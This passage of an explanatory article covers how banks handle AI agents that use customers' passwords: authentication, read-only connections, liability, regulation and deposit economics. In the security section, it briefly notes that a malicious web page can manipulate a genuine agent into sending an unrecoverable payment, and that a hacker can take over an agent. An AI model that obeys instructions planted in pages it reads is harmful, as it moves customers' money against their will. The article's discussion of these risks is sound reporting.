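The new contract terms may change less than the headlines suggest. American law already treats many payments as authorised when the customer gave the agent access, and a contract cannot remove consumers' federal rights over electronic transfers. The terms are therefore most open to challenge when a hacker takes over the agent, which is where TechRadar describes them as harshest.

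### Why a password hides the agent

A bank's server receives the same username, password and perhaps phone code whether the customer or an agent enters them. The National Law Review points out that the agent then has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. If it paid the repair shop $3,200, the bank's records would show a login and a payment by the customer. Under AP2, with the user absent, the records would include the agent's own signature and the user's $350 limit.

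A second login step does not necessarily keep an agent out. An agent that can read the customer's text messages can copy the code, and a customer who wants to let the agent in can type the code for it. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone is harder for an agent to pass alone, but once the customer has passed it, the agent can continue in the same session.

EU rules also require banks to check two independent proofs of identity for most online payments and tie each approval to a specific amount and payee. An agent with an approval for €320 cannot use it to send €3,200. This safeguard still depends on the customer reading the amount before approving it. AP2 lets the bank demand a similar check during a card purchase, which the customer must complete outside the agent.

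Shared passwords also make it hard to stop one particular agent. If a customer no longer trusts an agent and asks the bank to stop it, the bank has no separate permission to cancel, so it has to reset the customer's own login details. The National Law Review therefore advises banks to prepare for such requests.

Schwab's figures show that banks can still identify some agents. They can look for signs such as a connection from a data centre or unusually fast clicks, since the password does not reveal an agent. These methods have limits. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reports that in 2019 a bank asked Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts to dispute fees, for a list of its internet addresses, and later warned that it might block them. Cushion's founder replied that companies like his could get around any block.

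The number of blocked attempts therefore includes only the agents that Schwab recognised. Wurster told reporters that there had been few attempts, and suggested in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* that people were not yet using agents in this way. He may be right, but agents running in a customer's own browser would be harder to detect and would be missing from his daily reports.

### Why read-only access survived

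The banks that restricted agents generally still let customers share their data. A customer can connect an app through an approved company such as Plaid, which passes on balances and transactions but cannot move money. The bank's server enforces this limit, as Gmail's would have if Summer Yue had given her agent read-only access. The bank can also cancel one app's access without changing the customer's password.

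Schwab is developing connections of this kind for AI tools, using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking them to outside data. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the standard does not make a connection read-only, so the protection comes from the permissions Schwab sets. Google has also given Gemini a read-only feature for analysing spending, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November.

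Read-only access still carries a risk of irreversible harm, because an agent that reads bank statements can disclose their contents to others.

It is also unclear whether American banks must provide such access. A rule that the CFPB issued in October 2024 would have required them to share account data, free of charge, with third parties that customers had authorised. A federal court in Kentucky blocked its enforcement, and the agency is now rewriting it. The National Law Review expects the new version to influence how banks treat agents, because the open questions include who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

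### Security, liability and cheap deposits

The banks have a good case against shared passwords. A customer who gives an agent a password has to trust the agent's provider to store it safely, and criminals can set up fake agents to collect passwords. A malicious web page can also manipulate a genuine agent into sending a payment that the bank cannot recover. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to The Paypers, and officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

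David Sacks, whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, argued that most of the activity Axios described came from agents that users had authorised, and that it was in no way a cyberattack. In a fuller statement in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he urged banks to support such agents. He cited American Express, which Muse users can connect through an approved channel that lets them limit or withdraw the agent's access. But he called read-only access a sensible interim step and advised caution about letting agents move money with a customer's password. He therefore disagreed with the banks more about what should replace shared passwords than about whether to allow them.

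Some customers want this help. PYMNTS reports that 37% of the heaviest AI users already use AI as their main tool for managing money. Consumers in the same research wanted an agent to ask before completing a purchase, which is close to what Moynihan proposes.

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle money from a current account, which pays 0.1% on average in the United States, to one paying 3.3% or more. A household with $10,000 to spare would earn about $320 more a year. Apollo, an investment firm, calculated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, or nearly half their combined earnings. The real cost would probably be lower, because customers need some of this money for bills and not everyone would use an agent.

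The banks themselves have raised the movement of deposits with regulators, so it is reasonable to suspect that it influences their policy, but the evidence that it drives the blocks is weaker. Wells Fargo has as much reason to protect its deposits as the other two banks but did not impose a general block. An agent with read-only access can also tell a customer where to get a better rate, leaving the customer only the transfer to make. Amazon, Delta and Yelp, which have no deposits to protect, have shut out agents too, though they may have commercial reasons of their own.

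JPMorgan's plans fit either explanation. It is building a tool called Smart Cash that moves customers' idle money for them, which could earn them more interest while keeping the money at the bank. The Cushion case is another reason for caution about the banks' motives. The bank wanted the start-up to use an approved intermediary, but Cushion's founder feared this would stop the app from disputing fees, which had won customers nearly $1 million in refunds.

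Security concerns justify blocking agents from logging in with passwords, but they are a weaker reason to refuse a safer connection that has its own key, a low cap and the customer's approval for each payment. The banks' priorities will be easier to judge once such a connection is available. JPMorgan has given no date for one, and Schwab's planned connections will not move money. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard that would let customers give an agent either read-only or fuller access, but The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists payments only as a possible later addition. The most detailed limits on agents currently apply to card purchases, and there is no comparable standard for bank transfers, which are much harder to recover.
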